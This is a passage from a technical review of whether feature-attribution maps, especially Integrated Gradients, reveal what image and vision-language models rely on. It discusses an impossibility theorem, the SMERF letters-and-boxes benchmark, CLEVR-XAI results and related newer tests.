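so no test based on the scores can beat guessing in the worst case. The theorem has two assumptions. The class of possible models must be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. And the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the hypothesis is about, so that the model has room to behave differently there.

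### Why one map fits opposite models

The proof depends on the fact that a model's behaviour far from the image can be adjusted to produce any score. For example, suppose the only input is a single pixel, with brightness 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Completeness then requires the pixel's score to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0.

Suppose a network outputs 0.4 when a pixel's brightness is 0, 0.6 at 0.9 and 0.7 at 1, with straight lines in between. A second network outputs 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 at the same three points. Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of 0.3 in both networks. But near the image, where the pixel's brightness is 1, brightening the pixel slightly raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. Raising the first network's output at brightness 0 from 0.4 to 0.9 changes the pixel's score to −0.2, even though the network behaves exactly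 the same between brightness 0.9 and 1.

Linearity extends this to a whole image. Take a network whose output is a sum of separate curves, one for each pixel, so that $F(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Each pixel's score is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$$

The shape of each curve near $x_i$ and its height at $x'_i$ can be chosen independently. Any set of scores is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the image, as long as every pixel differs from its baseline value. A pixel that is black in both the image and the baseline always scores zero, so its score is no more informative about the model's behaviour than the others.

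The inequality follows from comparing two networks with the same map, where the hypothesis is true for the first and false for the second. A test that uses only the map rejects the hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both, so it is right about the first with probability $1-p$ and about the second with probability $p$. Specificity and sensitivity are worst-case probabilities of being right, so they are at most $1-p$ and $p$, and their sum is at most 1.

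The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient answers such questions correctly if the changes are small enough. How small depends on the network, since the gradient does not show where the output next bends. When the output is saturated, a gradient of zero is useless for dividing up the total rise, but it correctly describes the effect of a small change.

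### Worst cases and trained networks

One objection is that the proof uses networks built for the purpose, whereas training might favour smoother functions, which behave similarly near the baseline and near the image. For a fully linear model, dividing a pixel's score by its change in brightness gives the slope exactly, and for a nearly linear network the result would be almost as accurate.

But a score can be misleading even without a specially built network. Suppose the output has one slope over the first half of the path and another over the second half, drawn independently from the same distribution, with rises and falls equally likely. The score has the sign of the steeper slope. The two slopes have opposite signs half the time, and the earlier one is steeper in half of those cases, so the score has the wrong sign for the slope at the image a quarter of the time.

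The sign is therefore wrong exactly one quarter of the time, compared with one half for guessing. With more bends, the error rate rises. If the path has ten equal parts with normally distributed slopes, the sign is wrong about 40 percent of the time.

Trained networks don't have random slopes, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how often their scores mislead. But as Bilodeau and colleagues note, researchers have already seen interpretability methods fail in many cases. Anyone who relies on the structure that training adds would have to identify it and show that it makes the scores informative.

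Trained classifiers resemble the constructed networks in one respect. In the classifiers that Miglani and colleagues measured, the output rises early in the path, so most of the credit comes from faded images, regardless of how the classifier behaves near the original image.

More recent work has mostly examined where this theorem stops applying. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduces a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, so the theorem does not cover it. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them has no effect. The theorem therefore does not prove that this method fails, but that does not establish that its scores are informative.

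*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit and formalises it in the proof checker Lean. When features are collinear, meaning they carry overlapping information, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In 68 percent of 77 public datasets, retraining with a new random seed changed which feature SHAP ranked first. This result concerns differences between separately trained models, and SHAP still computes each model's Shapley values correctly.

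### From slopes to rules

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about how the output changes when one feature varies near the image. Whether Box1 is relevant under a planted rule depends instead on the effect of removing the whole box. For the separate-curve networks in the proof, IG measures the effect of removal exactly, because $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ is the change in output from resetting pixel $i$ to its baseline value. The theorem therefore does not imply that IG must highlight irrelevant objects, or that it can never distinguish two rules.

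The last step of the proof also applies to rules, however, because it needs only two models with the same map. The AND and OR networks have the same map for the picture with both boxes, where each box scores ½. A reader who sees this map and answers "AND" with probability $p$ is right about the AND network with probability $p$ and about the OR network with probability $1-p$. The maps differ for a picture with a single box, which scores 0 under AND and 1 under OR. But the networks' answers to that picture also differ, so a reader can tell the rules apart without a map.

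This argument holds exactly only if the networks treat the two boxes alike. Kim and colleagues' boxes differ in size, and a trained network may respond to the larger one at a lower brightness than the smaller one. The maps for AND and OR could then differ, but a reader would still need to know whether the difference came from the rule or from how each network handles faint boxes.

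## Controlled experiment: seven planted rules in images of letters and boxes

The proofs and hand calculations deal with functions that someone wrote down, but a network that learns its rule from example pictures may respond to faint or irrelevant objects in ways nobody specified. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called SMERF (Simulated Model Reasoning Evaluation Framework) to examine the maps of such networks. Its pictures of letters and boxes form a family of datasets called TextBox.

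Earlier tests mostly checked whether a map highlights the object a person would expect, such as the bat in a picture of a baseball bat. If the model relied on something else in the picture, a correct map would fail this test and a wrong one might pass. SMERF avoids this problem because the experimenters decide which objects the answer depends on, and they check the trained network before judging its maps.

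### The pictures and the rules

Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels with a black background. It may contain a letter, a 10-by-10 box called Box1, and a 4-by-4 box called Box2, all white and placed at random. The letter can be A, B, or missing, and each box can be present or missing, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of picture. Pictures of the same kind differ only in where the objects are.

In the talk accompanying the paper, Kim and colleagues matched the objects to a baseball scene, with the letter B as the bat, the large box as the glove and the small box as the hitter. The benchmark has seven rules.

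| Rule | The answer is yes if | Kinds of picture used |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | the letter is a B | 8 |
| Box1 | Box1 is present | 12 |
| Both boxes | Box1 and Box2 are both present | 12 |
| Box2 selects Box1 | with Box2: Box1 is present; without Box2: the letter is a B | 10 |
| Box1 selects Box2 | with Box1: Box2 is present; without Box1: the letter is a B | 10 |
| Box2 selects the letter | with Box2: the letter is a B; without Box2: Box1 is present | 10 |
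| Box1 selects the letter | with Box1: the letter is a B; without Box1: Box2 is present | 10 |

Kim and colleagues classify the letter rule and the Box1 rule as simple and the other five as complex. They treat the letter as the feature a model is supposed to use and the boxes as spurious features, which only correlate with the right answer in the training data. A model with the letter rule ignores the spurious features, while one with the Box1 rule or the both-boxes rule relies on them completely. A model with one of the four conditional rules relies on them partly.

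Some rules can't classify every kind of picture. The letter rule, for example, can't classify a picture without a letter, so Kim and colleagues left out the four kinds without letters for that rule. They left out two kinds for each conditional rule for the same reason.

### Checking that the networks follow the rules

Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images, on each rule. If a smaller network did not reach near-perfect accuracy, they used one with four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, which has fewer than a million weights. The answer under the both-boxes rule is yes for only three of the twelve kinds of picture, so they added extra pictures of those three to its training set.

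They then tested every network on new pictures, one kind at a time, which exposes wrong rules that overall accuracy could hide. If a network trained on the both-boxes rule had only learned to look for Box2, it would still be right about nine of the twelve kinds, but wrong about every picture that contains Box2 without Box1.

The networks for the two simple rules scored 100 percent on every kind of picture. Across all seven rules, accuracy was below 95 percent in only three of the 72 combinations of rule and kind of picture. The lowest accuracy was 90 percent, for the network in which Box2 selects the letter, on pictures with both boxes and a B. So the networks do follow their rules, with few errors.

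### Scoring a map

Kim and colleagues tested 15 methods. Ten were Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, four variants of LRP and two of DeepLIFT. The other five were SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image; DeConvNet and guided backpropagation, which alter the gradient where it passes through a ReLU; Deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP; and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's later layers. For comparison, they added two procedures that don't use the network, random scores and an edge detector.

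Their main measure is the attribution share, which they call the attribution focus level. Let $a_i \ge 0$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the map and $R$ the set of pixels in the relevant objects. The primary share is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in R} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

and the secondary share is the same fraction for the irrelevant objects. Whatever remains falls on the background. Kim and colleagues note that the two shares can't exceed 1 together, which is true only if no value is negative. The shares therefore can't register whether an object raised or lowered the output.

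In one illustration, each pixel of a relevant object has the value 1, each pixel of an irrelevant object has 0.8, and each background pixel has 0.001. The primary share is 0.75 and the secondary share is 0.24. The more common overlap measure keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, so it counts none of the irrelevant object's pixels.

A map passes if its primary share is above 0.5, a threshold that Kim and colleagues took from the usual practice with overlap scores and consider lenient. On their poster, they define failure as a secondary share larger than the primary share. A map with most of its total attribution on the background can't pass, but it fails only if the irrelevant objects receive more attribution than the relevant ones.

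### Results for the simple rules

Most methods pass on average for the letter rule and the Box1 rule. This roughly agrees with earlier experiments in which researchers pasted an object from one photograph onto the background of another, so they knew what the model used.

The averages do not show that the primary share falls as a picture contains more objects, even though the rule stays the same. Under the Box1 rule, almost every method has its lowest primary share on pictures that contain all three objects. LRP-Epsilon, a variant of LRP, stays above 0.5 even there. Under the letter rule, the worst cases are spread over several kinds of picture. On the poster, Kim and colleagues report that only a handful of methods succeed on the simple rules.

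Passing on average is also less of an achievement than it seems, because the share depends on the size of the objects. Consider a map that gives the same value to every white pixel and zero to the background, whatever the network does. If the boxes are filled in, Box1 has 100 white pixels and Box2 has 16. Suppose the letter has 50. Under the Box1 rule, such a map has these primary shares:

| Objects in the picture | Primary share of an evenly lit map |
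|---|---|
| Box1 | 100% |
| Box1, Box2 | 86% |
| Box1, letter | 67% |
| Box1, Box2, letter | 60% |

This map passes on every picture that contains Box1, and its share falls as objects are added. Under the letter rule, it scores 100 percent when the letter is alone, 76 percent with Box2, 33 percent with Box1 and 30 percent with both. The average is 60 percent, which also passes. A completely diffuse map can therefore do reasonably well on average for both simple rules without containing any information about the network.

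Kim and colleagues also found evidence that the methods distinguish relevant objects from irrelevant ones to some extent. They compared the mean value per pixel inside the two groups, so larger objects had no advantage. An evenly lit map would give both groups the same mean. Under the Box1 rule, the relevant pixels were brighter on average for every kind of picture. Under the letter rule they were usually brighter, but for some methods and some pictures the irrelevant boxes had a slightly higher mean.

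### Results for the complex rules

For the five complex rules, no method reaches the 0.5 threshold on average, and every method fails badly on some kinds of picture. Results for the same network also differ sharply between kinds of picture. According to the poster, almost all methods put more attribution on irrelevant objects than on relevant ones in more than half of the images. The per-pixel means also favour the irrelevant objects, by much larger gaps than under the simple rules.

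The clearest failure occurs when Box1 selects Box2. In a picture with Box1 and a B, the answer is no because Box2 is missing, and Kim and colleagues count Box1 as the only relevant object. The network answered every such test picture correctly, yet 13 of the 15 methods had their lowest primary share on these pictures, and most of those 13 put more attribution on the letter than on Box1. For this rule, all 15 methods had a lowest share below 0.5.

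A uniform map would do better, since it would pass on this picture as long as the letter has fewer than 100 white pixels. These maps are therefore worse than diffuse, because they give more weight to an object that could be deleted without changing the answer.

### Seven rules, one kind of map

Kim and colleagues illustrate the identifiability problem with a grid of IG maps for four pictures and all seven networks. Each map highlights every object in its picture to some degree, whichever network produced it.

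The maps highlight objects that the networks' rules don't use. The maps for the letter-rule network should highlight only the letter, but they also highlight the boxes, including the large Box1. The maps for the Box1 network highlight the letter and Box2, which should both be dark. The both-boxes network ignores the letter completely, but its maps highlight it. In each conditional network, the switch makes one of the three objects in a full picture irrelevant, but the maps highlight all three.

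A picture with both boxes and a B makes the best test because all seven networks should answer yes to it, so the rule can't be inferred from their answers. The table lists the relevant objects, including both a switch and the object it selects, and the scores IG would give each object according to the hand calculation from a black baseline.

| Rule | Relevant objects | Box1 | Box2 | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
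| Letter | letter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Box1 | Box1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Box1, Box2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Box2 selects Box1 | Box1, Box2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Box1 selects Box2 | Box1, Box2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Box2 selects the letter | Box2, letter | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Box1 selects the letter | Box1, letter | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Even a perfect map of the relevant objects could not distinguish all seven rules, because three of them make exactly the two boxes relevant. The calculated IG scores have a different ambiguity. They are the same whether Box2 selects Box1 or selects the letter, although these two rules use the switch in opposite ways. On the path from the black picture, both branches contribute equally, and the totals do not depend on which one remains at the end.

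But the calculation still distinguishes five groups of rules, and it always leaves at least one object completely dark. In the trained networks' maps, no object stays dark, so a viewer can't tell even these five groups apart, at least by eye.

In their talk, Kim and colleagues showed the audience one picture and the maps from four unnamed models, and asked whether any model relied only on the text. The next slide showed what the models relied on, including the big box, both boxes and the text.

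Kim and colleagues found the same thing in the paper's similar grids for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT, and a form of LRP called LRP-Z. IG, LRP and DeepLIFT are closely related, so agreement among the four methods is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations. The plain gradient result is the most informative, because that method uses neither a baseline nor a path.

### How well the hand calculations fit

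The calculation does predict a problem in the picture where 13 methods did worst. When Box1 selects Box2 and the picture contains Box1 and a B, Box1 gets a score of −1/2 and the B gets +1/2. If the map ignores signs, each object gets half of the total, although only Box1 is relevant.

It does not explain why the letter usually got more than half. One possible reason is the output on the black picture. The calculation sets it to 0, but an empty picture has no right answer under this rule, so it was one of the kinds that Kim and colleagues left out of training. The network's output there could be anything. Call that output $c$, and keep the other outputs at 0 for no and 1 for yes. The scores become

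$$\text{Box1: } -\frac{1+c}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{letter: } \frac{1-c}{2}$$

With $c = 0$, this is the even split. With $c = 0.6$, Box1 gets 80 percent of the unsigned total, which is a clear pass. If the output is a logit, $c$ can also be negative, which means that the network answers "no" for both this picture and an empty one, but with a lower logit for the empty one. With $c = -0.4$, Box1 gets only 30 percent. The rule and the network's outputs on its training pictures are the same in all three cases, so whether the map passes depends on the network's output for the empty picture, which was not in the training set.

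The same uncertainty affects the letter rule and the rule in which Box2 selects Box1, because neither defines an output for the empty picture. Sundararajan and colleagues advised users to check that the output on the baseline is close to zero, but the training data for these rules do nothing to ensure that it is.

Although IG's failure matches the calculation, the path can't be the whole explanation, because at least one method that doesn't use a path also failed. Three of the 15 methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and gradient times input) use only gradients at or near the complete picture. By the calculation, the gradient there is −1 for Box1 and 0 for the letter, so all three should have passed easily. Only two methods were exceptions, so at least one of these three was among the 13 that did worst on this picture, with a share below 0.5 like the rest.

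The mismatch between the calculation and the maps is clearer for the simple rules. Under the letter rule, the output depends only on the letter, so the calculation gives Box1 a score of exactly zero, whatever the path, the threshold or the speed at which the network recognises each object. Yet Box1 is bright in the trained network's maps. The calculation also doesn't explain the falling share under the Box1 rule, because it gives Box1 a score of 1 however many other objects there are.

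For the conditional rules, a more realistic version of the calculation could produce the observed maps. The calculation gives their switch a score of zero in the full picture only because the network's responses to the two selectable objects grow at the same rate. If a network recognised Box1 sooner than the letter, the two halves of the switch's score would no longer cancel, and the map would highlight all three objects.

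There are several ways in which Box1 could become bright under the letter rule.

- The network's answer may ignore Box1 while its score does not. Adding Box1 might lower the score for "B" from 6 to 4, with the score for "A" still far below. The answer is the same, and accuracy stays at 100 percent, but an attribution method explains the score. In that case the bright box is a correct report of something that the accuracy check did not look for.
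- Box1 may affect the score only in faded pictures, which IG includes and the accuracy check does not.
- The scores of individual pixels may cancel. If half of Box1's 100 pixels score 0.01 and the other half −0.01, the box adds nothing to the output, but in a map without signs it has a total of 1, as much as a letter that accounts for the whole answer.

Plain gradient maps also highlight every object, even though the gradient is computed only on the complete picture, so faded pictures can't be the only cause. The trained networks must be sensitive to the pixels of irrelevant objects when those objects are fully visible, as we would expect when letters and boxes can appear in the same places.

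The attribution share can't separate the other two explanations, because it ignores the signs of the pixel scores. A test on the same networks could easily separate them by erasing Box1 and comparing the change in the network's score with the signed sum of the box's pixel scores. If the network's score hardly changes and the signed sum is near zero, the brightness comes from positive and negative pixel scores that cancel out.

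This comparison assumes that Kim and colleagues ran IG from a black baseline. Their paper does not name the baseline and refers readers to their published code for such settings. For most methods they used a modified version of iNNvestigate, a library of attribution methods. The library's documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate* page, describes IG as integrating gradients between the input and "a reference" but gives no default. Black is the common choice, and it would explain why the scores fall on the objects and not on the black background. With a grey or white baseline, the background would also receive scores.

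### Other networks and other backgrounds

Small networks and plain pictures might have caused the problem, so Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes. They first tried two much larger architectures, AlexNet and VGG16. Both the average and worst results were again lower for the complex rules than for the simple ones. They left DeepLIFT out of this comparison because its software did not support one of the layers.

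They also trained networks to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to alter the network's answer. Other researchers had found that gradients in such networks highlight irrelevant objects less. The results partly supported this. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did better on the simple rules than they had with ordinary networks, but every method still did markedly worse on the complex rules than on the simple ones.

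The remaining changes were to the background. In one version, each background pixel had random red, green and blue values between 0 and 150, where 255 is full brightness. The networks still learned all seven rules almost perfectly, but the lowest primary shares fell for all methods, even for the simple rules.

The last version used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, with the same letters and boxes on top. Accuracy was 98 or 99 percent for five of the rules and 93 percent for the other two, the both-boxes rule and the rule in which Box2 selects the letter. All methods were far below the threshold in their worst kinds of picture, even on the simple rules. The gap between simple and complex rules remained but was smaller than with a black background. The overall drop was larger than with random noise.

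Kim and colleagues conclude that their results on black backgrounds are roughly an optimistic upper limit on how well the methods could do on real photographs. The stadium results only partly support this. On a black background, methods that multiply by the pixel value can score only the objects, so the primary and secondary shares add up to 1. On a stadium background, the two boxes cover less than 3 percent of the pixels, and the rest of the image can also receive part of the total score. A low primary share may therefore reflect a noisy map rather than more confusion between relevant and irrelevant objects. Showing such confusion would require a secondary share that is large compared with the primary one.

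The photographs were also only backgrounds. The relevant objects were still three white shapes, and the networks had learned nothing else. A classifier trained on a thousand kinds of real objects might handle irrelevant objects better or worse, and adding a background to TextBox doesn't show which.

### What counts as the right map

The results for the conditional rules depend on which objects a map should highlight, and Kim and colleagues changed their decision about this before publication. An earlier draft of the paper describes a similar experiment in which a patch decides the answer if a switch is present, and a character decides it otherwise. That draft counted only the deciding object as relevant, while the published version also counts the switch.

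In the draft, as in the published version, the average overlap with the relevant object was below 0.5 for every method. Most methods in the draft did reasonably well when the patch was relevant and much worse when the character was, which suggests that they favoured the patch in either case. But in the published experiment, the most common failure was to highlight the letter more strongly than the box.

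A decision can also depend on a missing object. Under the both-boxes rule, the answer for a picture with only Box1 is no because Box2 is missing. According to the table on Kim and colleagues' poster, this is one of nine kinds of picture, out of twelve under this rule, in which there is nothing to highlight. In six of those nine, the table's only requirement is that the letter not be highlighted. In all nine, completeness forces IG to assign any change in the output to objects that should not be highlighted or that do not count either way.

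None of this affects the letter rule and the Box1 rule when the deciding object is present. In those cases one object decides the answer, it is the relevant one under every reasonable definition, and the networks made no errors. The finding that Integrated Gradients highlights the boxes under the letter rule is therefore the most secure in the benchmark, although the primary shares look far worse for the complex rules.

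It is less certain what the findings mean for a person reading the maps, because the experiments involved no users, although a heading on the poster mentions users' difficulty in understanding models. Kim and colleagues looked at the maps themselves and judged them hard to tell apart. They also published most of the shares as charts, so other researchers can't easily compare the size of the differences between rules. An object lit in all seven maps may still be brighter in some than in others, as the per-pixel means under the Box1 rule indicate. Someone who saw many maps from the same network, or a program trained to sort maps by rule, might learn to use those differences, but a reader has little chance of doing so from a single heatmap rescaled to its own brightest pixel.

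## Controlled experiments: questions about scenes with several objects

Kim and colleagues trained a separate network for each rule, but *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used one network and changed the relevant object by changing the question. The pictures are computer-rendered scenes of balls, blocks and cylinders, and a typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object determines the answer, so a good map should highlight that object and leave the rest dark. IG came much closer to this than the letters-and-boxes maps would suggest.

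### One network and many questions

Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes and generated two sets of questions about them. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects in random places, often partly hidden behind one another. Each object has one of eight colours, three shapes, two sizes and two materials. The 39,761 simple questions ask for one property of one object. The 100,000 complex questions may also compare objects, count them, or identify an object by its position relative to another.

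The network that answers them is a Relation Network, a design from Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. Four convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of cells, 7 by 7 in this case. A separate network reads the question word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, $q$. The scores for the possible answers are then

$$a = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big)$$

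where $o_i$ is the content of cell $i$, and $f$ and $g$ are small networks. The same $g$ processes every pair of cells. Because $g$ also receives the question, a pair can contribute a lot for one question and almost nothing for another. Santoro and colleagues give the example of a question about a large sphere, for which the relations between small cubes are probably irrelevant.

Arras and colleagues trained their copy on about 700,000 questions from CLEVR, a dataset for testing visual reasoning. The copy correctly answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions and 93.3 percent of the complex ones.

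A map that highlights all objects equally can pass some of the letters-and-boxes tests because one box is so large. It can't do well here because the target in a scene changes with the question. Suppose each of the $n$ objects in a scene is equally likely to be the target. Any map that stays the same for every question then has, on average, at most $1/n$ of its total on the target. If scenes with 3 to 10 objects are equally common, this limit averages 18 percent. An average share well above that shows that the map depends on the question.

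Arras and colleagues argue that ordinary image classifiers make a poorer test. They process the whole picture the same way up to the last layer, whichever class the map is for, so it is unsurprising if maps for different classes look alike. In the Relation Network, the question changes the processing.

The researchers did not delete objects to confirm which ones the network used, but the objects' properties are random, so a network that relied on the wrong object would often give the wrong answer. They also repeated the test with only colour questions, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself, and IG's result hardly changed.

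### How much of the map falls on the target

The main measure is the attribution share, which Arras and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy. They computed it only for questions the network answered correctly.

On simple questions, 71 percent of the IG map falls on the target, 26 percent on the other objects, and 3 percent on the floor. On average, the target covers 428 of the 2,654 pixels that objects occupy in a scene, so a map spread evenly over the objects would put only 16 percent on the target. The average target pixel therefore has about 14 times the value of the average pixel on another object.

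LRP did better, with 85 percent on the target and 96 percent on all objects. Even so, Arras and colleagues rank IG among the three most accurate methods they tested, along with LRP and guided backpropagation. This contradicts an earlier experiment in which other researchers erased the highest-scoring pixels, retrained the network and found IG no better than random scores. Arras and colleagues suspect that retraining changed the network too much for that test to reflect the original.

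The share varies widely between IG's maps, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. The median is 81 percent, above the average, because a minority of poor maps lowers the average.

The relevant objects are less obvious for complex questions. Each question comes with a short program that finds the answer in steps, and Arras and colleagues used the objects selected at these steps to define several nested regions. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, then the small brown sphere among them, then the other objects of the same size. The narrowest region contains only the sphere, because the question uniquely identifies no other object. The next region adds the other small objects. A wider one contains every object selected at any step, including a large shiny cylinder.

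| Region, complex questions | Share of all object pixels | IG | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniquely identified objects | 32% | 67% | 82% |
| The same, plus the last group selected | 39% | 70% | 84% |
| Every object selected at any step | 74% | 87% | 91% |
| All objects | 100% | 97% | 96% |

The results exclude counting questions, which the network answered less well, and questions whose correct answer is that no such object exists. The pixel shares cover all complex questions, so they allow only an approximate comparison.

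Arras and colleagues stress that IG loses only a few points between the simple questions and the narrowest region for the complex ones. But that region covers about twice as much of the object area as a single target does, so IG's share falls from more than four times what an even spread would give to only about twice. The 87 percent in the third row is even less impressive, since an even spread would already give 74.

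Some maps of wrong answers are also informative. When asked for the colour of a small yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown" with high confidence. None of the IG map fell on the ball, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. In another case, the network answered "blue" for a small purple block, and they think it used the colour of a large blue cube. IG still put 58 percent of its map on the purple block, compared with 37 percent for LRP, so the two methods gave different accounts of the error.

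### A baseline that matches the floor

Much of this success came from IG's baseline. Arras and colleagues tried a black image, the average of the training images, and a uniform grey with those images' average red, green and blue values. The grey worked best, closely followed by the average image. With the black baseline, the target's share on simple questions was only 27 percent.

The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the IG formula may explain this. The grey floor takes up most of the 84 percent of the picture that contains no object. It differs from a black baseline at every pixel, so it can receive scores, but with a grey baseline the factor is close to zero there. The 97 percent on objects is therefore partly due to multiplying by this factor, just as a black baseline confined the scores to the white shapes in the letters-and-boxes pictures. The plain gradient, which has no such factor, put 66 percent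 of its map on objects.

A grey baseline makes grey objects hard to highlight, but this does not explain why the target received so much more attribution than the other objects. Any object can be the target, so the effect would not favour targets in general.

Arras and colleagues chose the baseline by comparing the target shares that each one produced. They tuned the other methods' settings the same way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably even, but they point out that a user normally has no such measure to tune against. A user who doesn't know which object is relevant could still choose grey because the background is grey, but one who followed the usual advice and chose black would have had a much worse map.

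More recently, Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used the same scenes without questions and trained a standard image classifier to decide whether metal or rubber objects dominate a scene. With a black baseline, IG put 15.1 percent of its map on the objects, which cover 16.2 percent of the pixels. That is slightly less than the 15.4 percent for random scores.

Something besides the baseline must have contributed to the drop from 97 percent, because the plain gradient, which uses no baseline, also fell to 16.2 percent in Katakam's test, and every other method was close to chance as well. The network, the task and the way of combining the colour channels were all different. A black baseline also doesn't always produce poor maps. When Katakam placed a four-pixel shape at random in an 8-by-8 picture, 78 percent of IG's map fell on the shape, more than twice the share for any other method.

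### Does an uncertain network spread the scores?

Arras and colleagues suggest that some of the spread may come from the network itself. If the network is uncertain which object is relevant, the scores may be divided among several objects. A spread-out map would then accurately reflect that uncertainty.

They tested this by selecting answers that the network gave a probability above 0.99999. IG's target share rose from 71 to 75 percent, and LRP's from 85 to 90. This fits the suggestion but explains only a small part of IG's spread, because a quarter of the map still fell outside the target when the network was almost certain.

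The network may also rely partly on other objects even when it gives its answer a high probability. If the question is about a metal ball and there is a metal block beside it, both could push the network towards a confident answer of "metal". A attribution score on the block would then be correct. Removing the block and measuring the change in the network's score for "metal" would show whether this happens.

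For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, IG's share was 80 percent and LRP's was 91 percent. IG's higher share does not show that it became more selective, because a map spread evenly over the objects would also give a larger target a larger share. A thousand pixels make up 38 percent of the object area in an average scene, while the average target makes up 16 percent. Arras and colleagues take the results as a sign that maps improve when the question is easier, since large targets are less likely to be hidden.

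### Why the letters-and-boxes maps looked worse

The two benchmarks' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In most simple CLEVR-XAI questions, as in the simple letters-and-boxes rules, a single object determines the answer, and IG also passed on average for those rules. On the complex rules, Kim and colleagues report that IG's average attribution share narrowly reached 0.5, although no method reached 0.5 on their overlap measure.

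The baselines probably don't explain the difference. Kim and colleagues probably used a black baseline, which would have matched their background just as the grey one matches the floor. This reasoning doesn't apply to the stadium photographs, because no uniform baseline could match them.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers turned scores into maps. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining a pixel's red, green and blue scores. IG's target share was highest when they set negative scores to zero, squared the rest and added them. Squaring widens the gap between strong and weak scores, so the target looks more dominant.

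A rough calculation shows how much squaring can matter. It assumes that all target pixels share one brightness and all pixels on other objects share another. If the squared values differ by a factor of 14, the unsquared values differ by a factor of just under 4, and the target's share of the total on objects falls from 73 percent to about 42 percent. The unsquared map would then miss the 0.5 threshold that Kim and colleagues used. The other objects would also appear at about a quarter of the target's brightness instead of a fourteenth, so the map could easily seem to highlight everything.

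IG favours the target even when squaring has no effect on the score. Arras and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on how the pixels rank by value, which squaring leaves unchanged. For a target of 428 pixels, it takes the 428 highest values in the map and calculates the share that lie on the target. The average was 53 percent for IG and 72 percent for LRP, while an even spread over the objects would again give about 16 percent. Almost half of IG's top pixels therefore lie outside the target.

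A more fundamental difference is that the switch in CLEVR-XAI is the question, which is not part of the image. IG blends only the image with its baseline, so the network receives the complete question at every step. In the conditional letters-and-boxes rules, the switch is itself an object and fades in along the path with the other objects.

The hand calculation shows the effect. Let $b$ and $t$ stand for two objects, and let $q$ be 1 if the question is about $b$ and 0 if it is about $t$:

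$$F = q\,b + (1-q)\,t$$

The formula is the same as for a conditional rule with a box as the switch. If $q$ stays at 1 along the whole path, the gradient is 1 for $b$ and 0 for $t$, so $b$ gets all the credit. If $q$ rises from 0 to 1 with the objects, $b$ and $t$ each get half.

A real network has to match the words in the question to the objects in the image, which is harder when the objects are faint. Near the start of the path, a cyan sphere and a blue sphere are both almost grey. The network may respond to both until their colours become distinct, which would leave some credit on the wrong sphere even though the question never changes.

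The networks also differ. Arras and colleagues used a Relation Network, which feeds the question into every comparison, while Kim and colleagues used plain convolutional networks that received no question. Arras and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 passes through the data, with random crops and rotations, while Kim and colleagues stopped after at most 10. Longer training on more varied images might have removed some of the responses to irrelevant objects.

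IG's selectivity in CLEVR-XAI is still surprising. A network that follows the letter rule never needs the boxes, so it could in principle learn to ignore them completely. The Relation Network can't learn to ignore any object, because each one is the target of some question.

No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time. A simple start would be to compute the CLEVR-XAI shares without squaring. Researchers could also train one network on all seven letters-and-boxes rules, supplying the rule as a question. If the maps then became selective, the switch in the picture would be a likely cause of the original problem.

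### Newer tests on vision-language models

The Relation Network is small and was trained only on images of rendered shapes. Researchers have since run similar tests on vision-language models, which answer written questions about real images. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) describes a dataset of everyday photographs. Each photograph comes with a question that depends on one specific object, and a box marks that object.

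In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) included IG in a test of questions about spatial relations. They gave photographs to the model Qwen2-VL-7B and asked whether one named object was left of, right of, above or below another. To evaluate a map, they divided the area around the reference object into eight sectors and added up the scores in each, giving less weight to distant points. The map's error was the angle between the sector with the highest total and the true direction of the other object. Random maps have an average error of about 90 degrees.

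| Average error in degrees | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 75.3 | 79.1 | 90.7 |
| Best attribution method | 61.1 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Random scores | 89.9 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| Even scores inside the target's box | 32.7 | 15.0 | 14.2 |

IG did only slightly better than random on two datasets and no better on the third. These estimates are imprecise because Tan and colleagues ran IG on only 60 questions per dataset. If the directions were random, an average over 60 questions would typically be off by about 7 degrees, so even the two better results are weak evidence that IG found the right direction.

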